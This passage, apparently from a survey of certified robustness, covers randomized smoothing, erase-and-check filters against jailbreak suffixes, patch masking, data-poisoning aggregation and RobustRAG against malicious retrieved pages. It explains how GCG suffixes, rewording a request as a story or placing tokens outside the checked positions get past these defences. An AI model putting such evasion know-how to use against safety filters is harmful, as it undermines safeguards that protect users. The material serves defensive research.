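Raising the level of confidence takes far fewer extra copies than enlarging the radius. When all the copies agree, the number needed is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted error rate, so going from one false certificate in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more copies. The logarithmic growth answers the second point, but the rate can't reach zero, and an attacker who can keep submitting inputs gets a new chance with each one.

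The total computation is still large. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and that the standard procedure starts from scratch on every image.

Predicting a label takes much less computation than certifying it. With 100 copies, the smoothed ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, got 65% right and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. If the defender has certified an original image, the prediction vote alone will almost always return the same label or abstain on any altered version within the certified radius. But a defender who receives an unfamiliar image doesn't know whether a certified original is nearby, and has to certify the received image to find out how far its label holds. The attacker can also try to cause an abstention by moving the image to a point where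 the top two labels have nearly equal shares of the vote.

### More noise instead of more copies

The defender can avoid the steep growth in the number of copies by increasing σ. Since R is proportional to σ, doubling the noise doubles the radius for the same number of copies and the same agreement. However, accuracy falls because f has to recognise noisier images. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) measured both effects on CIFAR-10. With more noise, the average radius for correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80, but more images were misclassified and so had no useful certificate.

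Removing most of the noise before classifying can reduce this loss. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to recover clean images from noisy ones. Each noisy copy passes through the diffusion model once and then goes to an ordinary classifier. The same proof applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

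The table compares their ImageNet results with the original ones. All figures are percentages, and the last five columns give certified accuracy at increasing L2 distances.

| Method | σ | Unaltered images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
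| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the limited number of copies. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 per image, which can certify a distance of at most 3.2σ. At σ = 1, certifying a distance of 3 requires that no more than three of the 10,000 copies disagree.

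The denoiser helps most against small attacks. At a distance of 0.5 it gained 14 percentage points over the best earlier method, but at a distance of 3 it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for a network trained specifically on noisy images. The researchers think this happens because a diffusion model given a very noisy image tends to invent details, which may belong to another class. Running the model through its usual many steps made this worse, so they used a single step.

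Part of the improvement came from extra training data. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a larger collection reached 63.0%, compared with 55.7% for one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Further training on denoised images raised the second classifier to 63.8%.

Each check also takes more computation. The ImageNet denoiser and classifier together have 857 million parameters, and both must run on every copy. A more careful denoising procedure raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at σ = 1 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

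For L2 attacks on ImageNet, smoothing still certifies much more than the best Lipschitz network described above (54.3% compared with 22.4% at a distance of 1). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the smoothed classifier used models pretrained on additional data. DensePure, the certified method that FAR.AI cited, also combines smoothing with a diffusion model.

### Recent improvements

A single noise level σ suits some images better than others. A classifier may recognize a clear picture of a zebra under heavy noise but need light noise to tell two similar dog breeds apart. But the defender can't simply choose σ for each input, because the proof compares two noise distributions with the same σ, and an attacker might change the chosen σ by altering the image.

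*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solved this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One smoothed model picks σ from a short list, with a certified radius within which its choice stays the same. A second classifies the image using that σ, with its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, this gave relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier ways of adapting the noise, at distances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. It took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. On ImageNet, the paper reports gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

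Other work tries to cut the number of copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling by approximating the network near the input with a linear function and calculating how the noise would affect the result. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup is useful, but in the table above it extends the radius by less than half of σ once the radius is past 4σ. The linear function also only approximates the network, so a proof about the network has to account for the approximation error.

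### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing works much worse when the attacker can change every pixel a little. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 8/255 × √150,528 (about 12.2). Certifying that distance at σ = 1 would take around 3 × 10^34 copies. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

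Dividing the radius of an L2 certificate by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, gives an L∞ certificate. On ImageNet, an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of only about a third of 1/255 per value, and even a radius of 3 covers just under 2/255.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for a wide class of independent noise, not just Gaussian noise. Consider a classifier that decides by the sum of all d pixel values. An attacker who adds ε to each value shifts the sum by εd. Independent noise with standard deviation σ partly cancels out, so it typically shifts the sum by only σ√d. The attack's shift is therefore ε√d/σ times as large as the noise's, which can be large even when ε is small. Other shapes of independent noise have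 the same effect, because the sum of many independent terms is close to a bell curve whatever the shape of each term.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the requirement that noise be independent across pixels. To protect every possible f, the noise must make copies of an image hard to tell apart from copies of any permitted alteration. Otherwise, some f could return different labels for the two. This requires the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the L2 radius by √d gives close to the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

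*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the broadest of these limits. The limit holds even if the defender uses a different noise distribution for every input, as long as the robustness proof relies only on how often f returns each label. Attacks that concentrate on a few pixels are easier to certify against. Yang and colleagues certified 39% of ImageNet images at an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) of 4, enough to turn four pixel values from black to white, compared with 14% for an earlier method.

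A proof that uses more than label counts isn't subject to these limits. The verifiers in the previous section certified about 35% of CIFAR-10 images against L∞ changes of 8/255. Such changes can reach an L2 distance of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% at 1.5.

The effect of the number of pixels also depends on how much information they add. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. Averaging a 224 × 224 image with σ = 3.2 over 7 × 7 blocks gives a 32 × 32 image with noise of about 0.46 per value. A classifier can use this smaller image, but it loses any detail smaller than a block, and it has the same difficult task as when certifying a distance of 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

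Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the upper limit on the L2 radius also shrinks with the input dimension d, as 1/√d. The formula for R doesn't contain d, so any such loss must come from the noise that f can tolerate or from the winning class's share of the votes. To reduce the loss, they split the image into two smaller ones and smooth each separately. With equal halves, this raises the limit by a factor of about 2.8, but the limit still shrinks as 1/√d.

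### Smoothing text

Words aren't numbers, so noise for text must take another form, such as replacing words at random with synonyms. Suppose each noisy copy is made by replacing each word, independently with probability q, with a random choice from a fixed list that the word shares with its synonyms. If an attacker swaps k words for others on the same lists, the noise replaces all k of them with probability q^k, in which case the attack has no effect on that copy. The attack can therefore change the winner's share of the vote by at most 1 − q^k.

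With q = 0.9, 217 copies that all agree certify six swaps at 99.9% confidence. With q = 0.97, 155 agreeing copies certify 20 swaps. Certifying more swaps thus requires more noise rather than more copies, just as a larger σ allows a larger radius for images. If the lists contain only close synonyms, the text may keep its meaning even when nearly every word changes. If they contain the whole vocabulary, the certificate covers any substitution, but at q = 0.97 about 97% of the words in each copy are random, which leaves little to classify.

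The other option is to add Gaussian noise to a text's embedding, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent its words. The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) then applies, with distance measured between embeddings. If each swap moves a word's embedding by 0.4, k swaps move the text's embedding by 0.4√k, so a certified radius of 1 covers six swaps. It doesn't cover any swap that moves the embedding by more than 1. Most of the embeddings within the radius don't correspond to any text an attacker could type.

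Neither version covers most of the methods people use to get past a language model's safety training. Adding one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later word to a new position, so a position-by-position comparison counts almost the whole text as changed. Rewriting a request as a story changes its length, order and vocabulary at once. SmoothLLM also votes over altered copies, but its guarantee depends on the extra assumption described earlier.

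Smoothing also needs a short list of answers to count votes for. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the technique was designed for classification. Smoothing can certify a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, but votes are hard to count for free-form replies, because two noisy copies of a prompt will rarely produce the same reply word for word. The number of runs also makes smoothing slow for large models. At a tenth of a second per run, processing 100,000 copies of a single prompt would take nearly three hours.

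## Checking every place an attack of limited size could be

If an attack occupies only a small part of an input, a defender can remove it without knowing where it is. The defender deletes each place the attack could be, one at a time, and runs the model on what remains. One of these runs uses an input free of the attack, whatever the attack contained. Unlike voting over noisy copies, this method needs no randomness, and the number of runs depends on the number of places.

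### Erasing tokens from a prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to jailbreaks that add tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads) to a harmful request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter that classifies text as harmful or harmless. In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to d tokens at the end. The defender runs the filter on the received prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts, the defender refuses the prompt.

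Suppose an attacker appends 12 tokens to a request that the filter would have flagged. With d = 20, one of the 21 texts checked is the original request, so the filter flags it and the defender refuses. The same 21 checks work against every suffix of up to 20 tokens, whatever it contains.

The defender therefore refuses at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as the filter flags without one, and measuring that share requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by asking Llama 2, a general language model, whether a prompt was harmful. It flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. They built another by training DistilBERT, a much smaller model, on 400 of those requests and 400 harmless prompts. It flagged all of the remaining 120 requests. The certified detection rates are therefore 92% and 100%. When the DistilBERT filter was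 used on its own, GCG, an algorithm that searches for effective adversarial suffixes, reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero with 12 tokens.

The certificate also inherits the filter's weaknesses. A perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97.5%, and AdvBench requests mostly state their harmful purpose openly. The threat model only allows added tokens, so if an attacker rewrites a request as a story, the defender can't recover the original by removing tokens. A filter much weaker than the model it protects may also miss a harmful request that the model can follow.

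The number of checks depends heavily on where the added tokens may go. Suppose the defender receives a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of which the attacker may have added. If the added tokens are all at the end, 21 checks are enough. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, the defender has to erase every block of 1 to 20 tokens. There are 100 blocks of one token, 99 of two, and so on down to 81 of twenty, which makes 1,810 checks, or 1,811 with the unerased prompt. If there may be two blocks, each of up to 20 tokens, the defender needs about 1.3 million checks.

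If the 20 tokens can be scattered, the defender has to erase every possible set of up to 20 tokens, and there are about 7 × 10^20 such sets. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens. GCG adds a suffix, so it is covered by the version of the defence that checks only for suffixes, which takes the least computation. But an attacker who knows this version is in use has an obvious reason to put the tokens somewhere else.

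### False alarms

A prompt is refused if any single check flags it, so false alarms add up, as described earlier. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts, independently for each check, it refuses about 2% of harmless prompts with the 21 checks for a suffix and about 84% with the 1,811 checks for a block. To refuse only 2% with 1,811 checks, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless text in 90,000.

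A majority vote over the erased texts would cause fewer false alarms, but it would protect only against much shorter attacks. Kumar and colleagues proved that it can't certify safety against any suffix longer than d/2 tokens. Many of the erased texts still contain adversarial tokens that may make the filter label them safe, and others have lost so much of the request that they are no longer harmful.

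In tests on harmless prompts, false alarms were much rarer than the independent calculation suggests. When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defence accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The table gives the DistilBERT results for the harder attack patterns, measured on 120 harmless prompts with one graphics card.

| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens erased | Harmless prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
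|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 0 | 100% | 0.02 seconds |
| One block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 seconds |
| One block anywhere | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 seconds |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 seconds |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 seconds |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 seconds |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 seconds |

The times for one block level off because the prompts were short, about 14 tokens on average. A 14-token prompt has 95 blocks of up to 10 tokens and only 105 blocks of any length, so raising the limit from 20 to 30 adds no work. These results don't show how long a 100-token prompt would take. The times imply about 300 checks per second. At that speed, a 100-token prompt with a limit of 20 added tokens would take about 6 seconds for one block, over an hour for two blocks, and 75 billion years for scattered tokens. With a limit of six, scattered tokens would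 still take about seven weeks.

Checking every way to erase up to six scattered tokens from a 14-token prompt takes 6,476 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of error, almost every harmless prompt would set off an alarm, but only one of the 120 did. Either the filter's error rate was far below 0.1%, or its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Training on erased versions of harmless prompts probably helped. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of checks rose. For attacks inserted as one block, the researchers could raise Llama 2's limit only to 12 tokens before accuracy and running time became much worse.

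Better training can't remove every false alarm, because some harmless prompts become harmful when words are erased. For example, erasing the first five words of "Why is it illegal to build a bomb at home?" leaves "build a bomb at home?", which a good filter should flag. The more ways there are to erase tokens, the more harmless prompts this happens to.

Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without a certificate. One checks a random 30% of the erased texts. It detected over 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in less than 0.03 seconds each. The random sample includes the original request only 30% of the time, so most of these detections must have come from texts close to it. An attacker who found a suffix that fooled the filter on all of those nearby texts would evade detection about 70% of the time. Another version repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most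 raises the filter's harmfulness score. After nine deletions, it detected over 94% of the attacks and refused fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.

### Masking image patches

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image where the attacker can set the pixels to anything. Someone could print one and stick it on a real object. Certificates based on distance don't help much against patches. On a 224 × 224 image, a patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers only 2% of the area, but changing it from black to white moves the image by an L2 distance of 55.

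*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers part of the image with a mask and classifies the rest. For a 32-pixel patch, a mask of the same size would have to be tried in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. A larger mask can move in bigger steps. If the patch is p pixels wide and the mask moves s pixels at a time, a mask p + s − 1 pixels wide will completely cover the patch in at least one position. A 64-pixel mask moved in steps of 33 therefore needs only six positions in each direction, or 36 altogether.

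One of the 36 masked images is free of the patch, but the defender doesn't know which. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because a single "harmful" label decides the outcome. With the masked images, any of a thousand labels might be the right one, and the attacker may control the classifier's labels for most of the other 35.

PatchCleanser solves this with a second round of masks. Suppose a picture of a dog carries a patch designed to make it look like a cat. Most of the masked images are classified as "cat", one as "dog" and one as "fox". The defender takes each image whose label differs from the majority and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the first mask removed the patch, the second only hides a bit more of a clean picture, so all 36 answers are "dog" and the defender returns that label. The image labelled "fox" still contains some of the patch. One of the second masks removes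 it and changes the answer to "dog". Because the answers differ, the defender discards "fox". If no minority label passes this test, the defender returns the majority label.

This procedure is always right if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because one mask removes the patch and so gives the right label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because some second mask also removes the patch. If the right label is in the minority, the mask that removes the patch will pass. To certify an image, the defender therefore tests 36 single masks and 630 pairs, 666 runs in all. The defender also needs the image's true label, so certified accuracy is an estimate from labelled test images and doesn't certify the label of a new picture.

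Classifying an ordinary picture usually takes only the first 36 runs. In the worst case, 35 masked images disagree with the majority and the total reaches 1,296 runs, so an attacker who can't change the answer may still slow the defender down. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative whose worst-case number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It has the same certified accuracy but is slightly less accurate on clean images.

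Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, their best model had 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy. The same classifier without the defence had 84.8% clean accuracy. The best earlier certified defence in their comparison had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. With 36 masks, classifying an image took 0.67 seconds on average. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%.

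A larger patch doesn't require more masks if each mask is made larger, so the amount of computation can stay the same. With 36 masks in both cases, certified accuracy was 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 × 112, which covers a quarter of the image. For the larger patch, each mask is 130 pixels wide, and two of them can hide nearly two thirds of the image, leaving the classifier much less to use.

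Several patches are harder to defend against. For K patches, the defender has to try every combination of K masks, and certifying an image requires trying every combination of 2K. With 36 masks, two patches require 666 runs in the first round and 66,711 to certify, while three require 7,806 in the first round and about 2.4 million to certify. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

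The guarantee also depends on knowing the patch's size and shape. A patch larger than the defender assumed may not fit under any mask. An unknown shape is easier to handle than an unknown size, because a few masks can cover many shapes. Xiang and colleagues show that six rectangles can cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image, from 1 × 224 to 22 × 22 pixels. Certified accuracy was 49.8% against all of these patches, compared with 68.2% against squares alone.

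An earlier defence, Minority Reports, only detects patches and abstains when it finds one. With the same masks, it reached 74.3% certified accuracy, but an attacker can make it abstain every time.

Later work has adapted double masking to other settings. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to the network's intermediate results instead of the image, so the earlier layers need to run only once. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give an image several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the leading certified defence for single labels.

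### Splitting the training data

An attacker may also poison a model by tampering with its training data. Trying every combination of deletions would be impractical, since a data set of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among their predictions.

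A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Adding or deleting one example therefore can't move any other example to a different part, and it affects only one model. Levine and Feizi also made training deterministic, so the same part always produces the same model.

Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 150 votes for the winner, 60 for the runner-up and 40 for other labels. Adding or deleting one training example can at most move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead of 90 by two. The prediction therefore survives 45 such changes, or 44 if the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes one version and adds another, possibly in a different part of the training data, so the prediction survives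 about 22 altered examples. This holds even if the attacker chooses them with full knowledge of the defence.

The number of models grows only linearly with the size of the attack. Tolerating ρ changes takes at least 2ρ models, and 5.6ρ if the votes always split as in this example. But with more models, each gets less data, so in practice the split changes. The last column of the table gives the number of added or deleted examples at which certified accuracy is 50%.

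| Data | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | Not reached |

On MNIST, using two and a half times as many models raised the tolerance by only 14%. On CIFAR-10, using five times as many nearly halved it. The main obstacle is that each model is trained on too few examples to learn the task. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since training all 1,000 CIFAR-10 models took about five hours on one graphics card.

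A weaker threat model avoids much of this problem. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can learn general features from all the images and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 75.8% for a single model and 89.0% for the vote. For half the test images, the vote tolerated at least 392 changed labels.

Several papers build on this defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models in a structured way. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors if the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data.

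Splitting N training examples among models that each need m examples to be accurate gives about N/m models, and their vote can tolerate at most about N/(2m) changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the robustness of any defence. If the conjecture is right, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of that limit, and a defender could tolerate many more poisoned examples only by collecting more data or finding a learner that needs less.

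### Isolating retrieved documents

The same approach can protect a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents, such as web pages found by a search engine. Normally the model reads all the documents together, so a single malicious page can mislead it or give it new instructions. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a defense called RobustRAG. The model answers the question using one document, or one small group of documents, at a time, and the defender then combines the answers.

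For multiple-choice questions, a vote among the retrieved documents is enough to prove robustness. Suppose the search returns ten documents and the attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked. The other nine stay the same. If the winning answer leads by at least two votes among those nine, the inserted document can't change the result.

For free-form answers, RobustRAG counts keywords instead of whole replies. It extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the documents. With ten documents, the model runs 11 times, however many of the documents are malicious.

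Proving that the final answer is safe can take many more runs. Suppose a keyword must occur in three answers to survive, and the attacker controls one document. Words that occur in at least three honest answers always survive, and words in fewer than two never do, so the attacker can only affect words that occur in exactly two. If there are w of these, the defender generates a final answer for all 2^w combinations and takes the worst. Xiang and colleagues don't try to certify a question when w exceeds 15, because it would require more than 32,768 combinations.

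With two malicious documents, the attacker also controls words that occur in only one honest answer, and there are usually many more of those. With three, the attacker can insert any word. Raising the threshold would prevent this, but it would also remove more correct keywords.

For longer texts, RobustRAG combines the model's predictions one token at a time by adding up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. If one token leads by a wide enough margin, RobustRAG uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any documents. When the attacker could change which of these two tokens is used, the proof has to cover both continuations, so the number of texts to examine can double at every such token.

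On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly and had 38% certified accuracy, compared with 69% and no certified accuracy for the model without the defence. In tests with actual attacks, the defence reduced their success rate from over 90% to about 10%. Most of the experiments allowed one malicious document out of ten. Xiang and colleagues consider this realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who controls more pages than the defender assumed, and it doesn't guarantee that the honest pages are accurate. If several of them copied the same mistake, their agreement would make RobustRAG more likely to repeat it.

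### How the number of checks grows

The table compares the costs. In the formulas, n is the number of tokens in the received prompt and M is the number of masks. The examples use n = 100, d = 20 and M = 36.

| Defence | What the attacker may do | Runs to answer | Extra runs to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Add up to d tokens at the end | d + 1 (21) | None |
| Erase-and-check | Add one block of up to d tokens | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 (1,811) | None |
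| Erase-and-check | Add b blocks of up to d tokens each | On the order of (nd)^b (1.3 million for b = 2) | None |
| Erase-and-check | Scatter up to d tokens | One for every set of up to d tokens (7 × 10^20) | None |
| PatchCleanser | Add one patch | M to M² (36 to 1,296) | M(M + 1)/2 (666) |
| PatchCleanser | Add K patches | At least one for every set of up to K masks (666 for K = 2) | One for every set of up to 2K masks (66,711 for K = 2) |
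| Deep Partition Aggregation | Add or delete ρ training examples | At least 2ρ, each with its own model (90 for ρ = 45) | None |
| RobustRAG with keywords | Insert some of the retrieved documents | One per document, plus one (11 for ten documents) | Up to 2^w for w keywords under the attacker's control |

The work grows exponentially when the attack can be in several separate places and the defender needs a single run that excludes all of them. Deep Partition Aggregation avoids this because its parts don't overlap, so the unaffected models can outvote the others. The same is true of RobustRAG when it answers, but not when it certifies keywords.

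Voting works only if each part contains enough information to answer the question. A web page often does, and so may a thousand training images. A prompt usually can't be divided this way. Outvoting 20 scattered tokens would take 41 parts, so each part of a 100-token prompt would have only two or three tokens.

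## Why these guarantees cover only small changes

The certificates described so far cover changes of a few steps in pixel value, one or two patches, or about 20 added tokens. They don't cover larger changes partly because the number of cases or noisy copies to compute can grow exponentially with the size of the attack. Even with unlimited computation, the defender would still have to know where the right answer stays the same, and a network would have to exist that returns that answer everywhere in that region.

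### When the right answer changes within the radius

A guarantee that the model's answer won't change is useful only where the correct answer also stays the same. A large enough neighbourhood of any image contains images with a different correct label.

Nearly all pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. If an image contains only 0s and 1s, no L∞ change below 0.5 affects the rounded version, which proves robustness without any search or sampling. Suppose someone then takes a "1" and adds the strokes that would make it a "4", at a brightness of 0.45. People see a faint 4, but the classifier rounds the new strokes away and still returns "1", as the proof guarantees. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe an example of this kind in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial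 Robustness* and call it an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested how often robust models make this mistake. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program searched the training set for the closest digit with a different label, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the original to look more like that digit, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

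| Alteration | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 26 of the 784 pixels, by program | 55% |
| L∞ distance of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ distance of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ distance of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ distance of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high. Jacobsen and colleagues seem to report the same experiment and give 48% in their text, which fits the counts for the other outcomes.

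The researchers then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ distance of 0.4. On 100 digits that the program had altered within that distance, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's label would stay the same, even when the alteration made that label wrong.

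It is less clear how much training for robustness adds to the problem. On the successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 7 of 21 digits (33%), while a network trained to resist L∞ attacks of that size agreed on none. But the sample is small, and the ordinary network in the 2019 paper also got none right. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks for increasing distances. Agreement with people fell as the distance grew, and even networks trained for distances below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

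Certified accuracy can't reveal this mistake, because it compares the model's answers with the labels of the original images. MNIST's digits are also centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the test set contains nothing like the altered digits. With such uniform data, a model can rely on clues that have little to do with what makes a digit an 8, such as the number of bright pixels, which remains useful after L∞ changes of 0.4.

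Tramèr and colleagues give a simplified example with two features. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true label. The second is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature gives the same answer under any change up to 0.99, and its certified accuracy is almost perfect. But a change larger than 0.5 can flip the true label. Training on rotated and shifted digits made models rely less on features like the second, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

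For larger images, most certificates cover only distances well below this limit. The verifiers described earlier certified CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ distance of 8/255, whereas Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while the largest distance in the smoothing results above was 3. The limit is lower for small objects, because changing every value in a 4 × 4 pixel object by 0.5 moves the image an L2 distance of only 3.5. A radius that is safe for one picture may therefore be too large for another.

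### No formula for "means the same"

Ideally, a certificate would cover every change that preserves an image's meaning and no others, but a limit on distance can't separate the two kinds of change. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, gives the example of a stop sign. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, but the stickers change the image by more than any plausible L2 budget allows. With no budget, an attacker could repaint it as a yield sign, and "stop" would no longer be the right answer.

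L2 distance is a poor measure of how much a change alters an image's content. In a 224 × 224 image, putting a white sticker of 20 × 20 pixels on a pure red sign makes an L2 change of about 28, and darkening every pixel value by 0.1 makes a change of about 39. But Jacobsen and colleagues removed the ball from a photograph labelled "tennis ball" with a change of only 23.2. Any L2 budget large enough to cover the sticker would therefore also let an attacker remove the ball.

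Finding a distance that always matches the true labels is as hard as the original classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. A defender who could state the robustness requirement with such a distance could already classify perfectly with one labelled example of each class, by returning the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between the rest.

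This result rules out a complete definition, but a defender can still list some changes known to preserve meaning, such as small rotations or a single patch, and prove robustness to each. The attacker can then look for a change that isn't on the list. This problem hardly arises in some tasks, such as collision avoidance. The ACAS Xu networks take quantities such as distances, angles and speeds, so a box of inputs is a set of flight situations, and engineers can specify acceptable advice for the whole set. Another approach, discussed in the next section, lets the attacker submit any input and the defender abstain.

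### Almost every point is near a boundary

Even with a perfect definition of meaning, robustness to large changes might be impossible for geometric reasons. Someone who starts anywhere in the Earth's northern hemisphere and travels up to 640 km (0.1 times the planet's radius) can reach only a narrow band south of the equator, which leaves about 45% of the surface out of reach. On a sphere with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same relative distance leaves at most 1.3 points in 10 million out of reach.

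The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each is typically about 0.018 from zero, so nearly every point is close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when we expand it by a given distance. Any region that covers at least half the sphere, however irregular, therefore covers at least as much after expansion as a hemisphere expanded by the same distance.

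Shafahi, Huang and colleagues applied this to classifiers in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). For any classifier, if a label covers at most half of the sphere, the other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point with that label is within 0.1 of a point with a different one.

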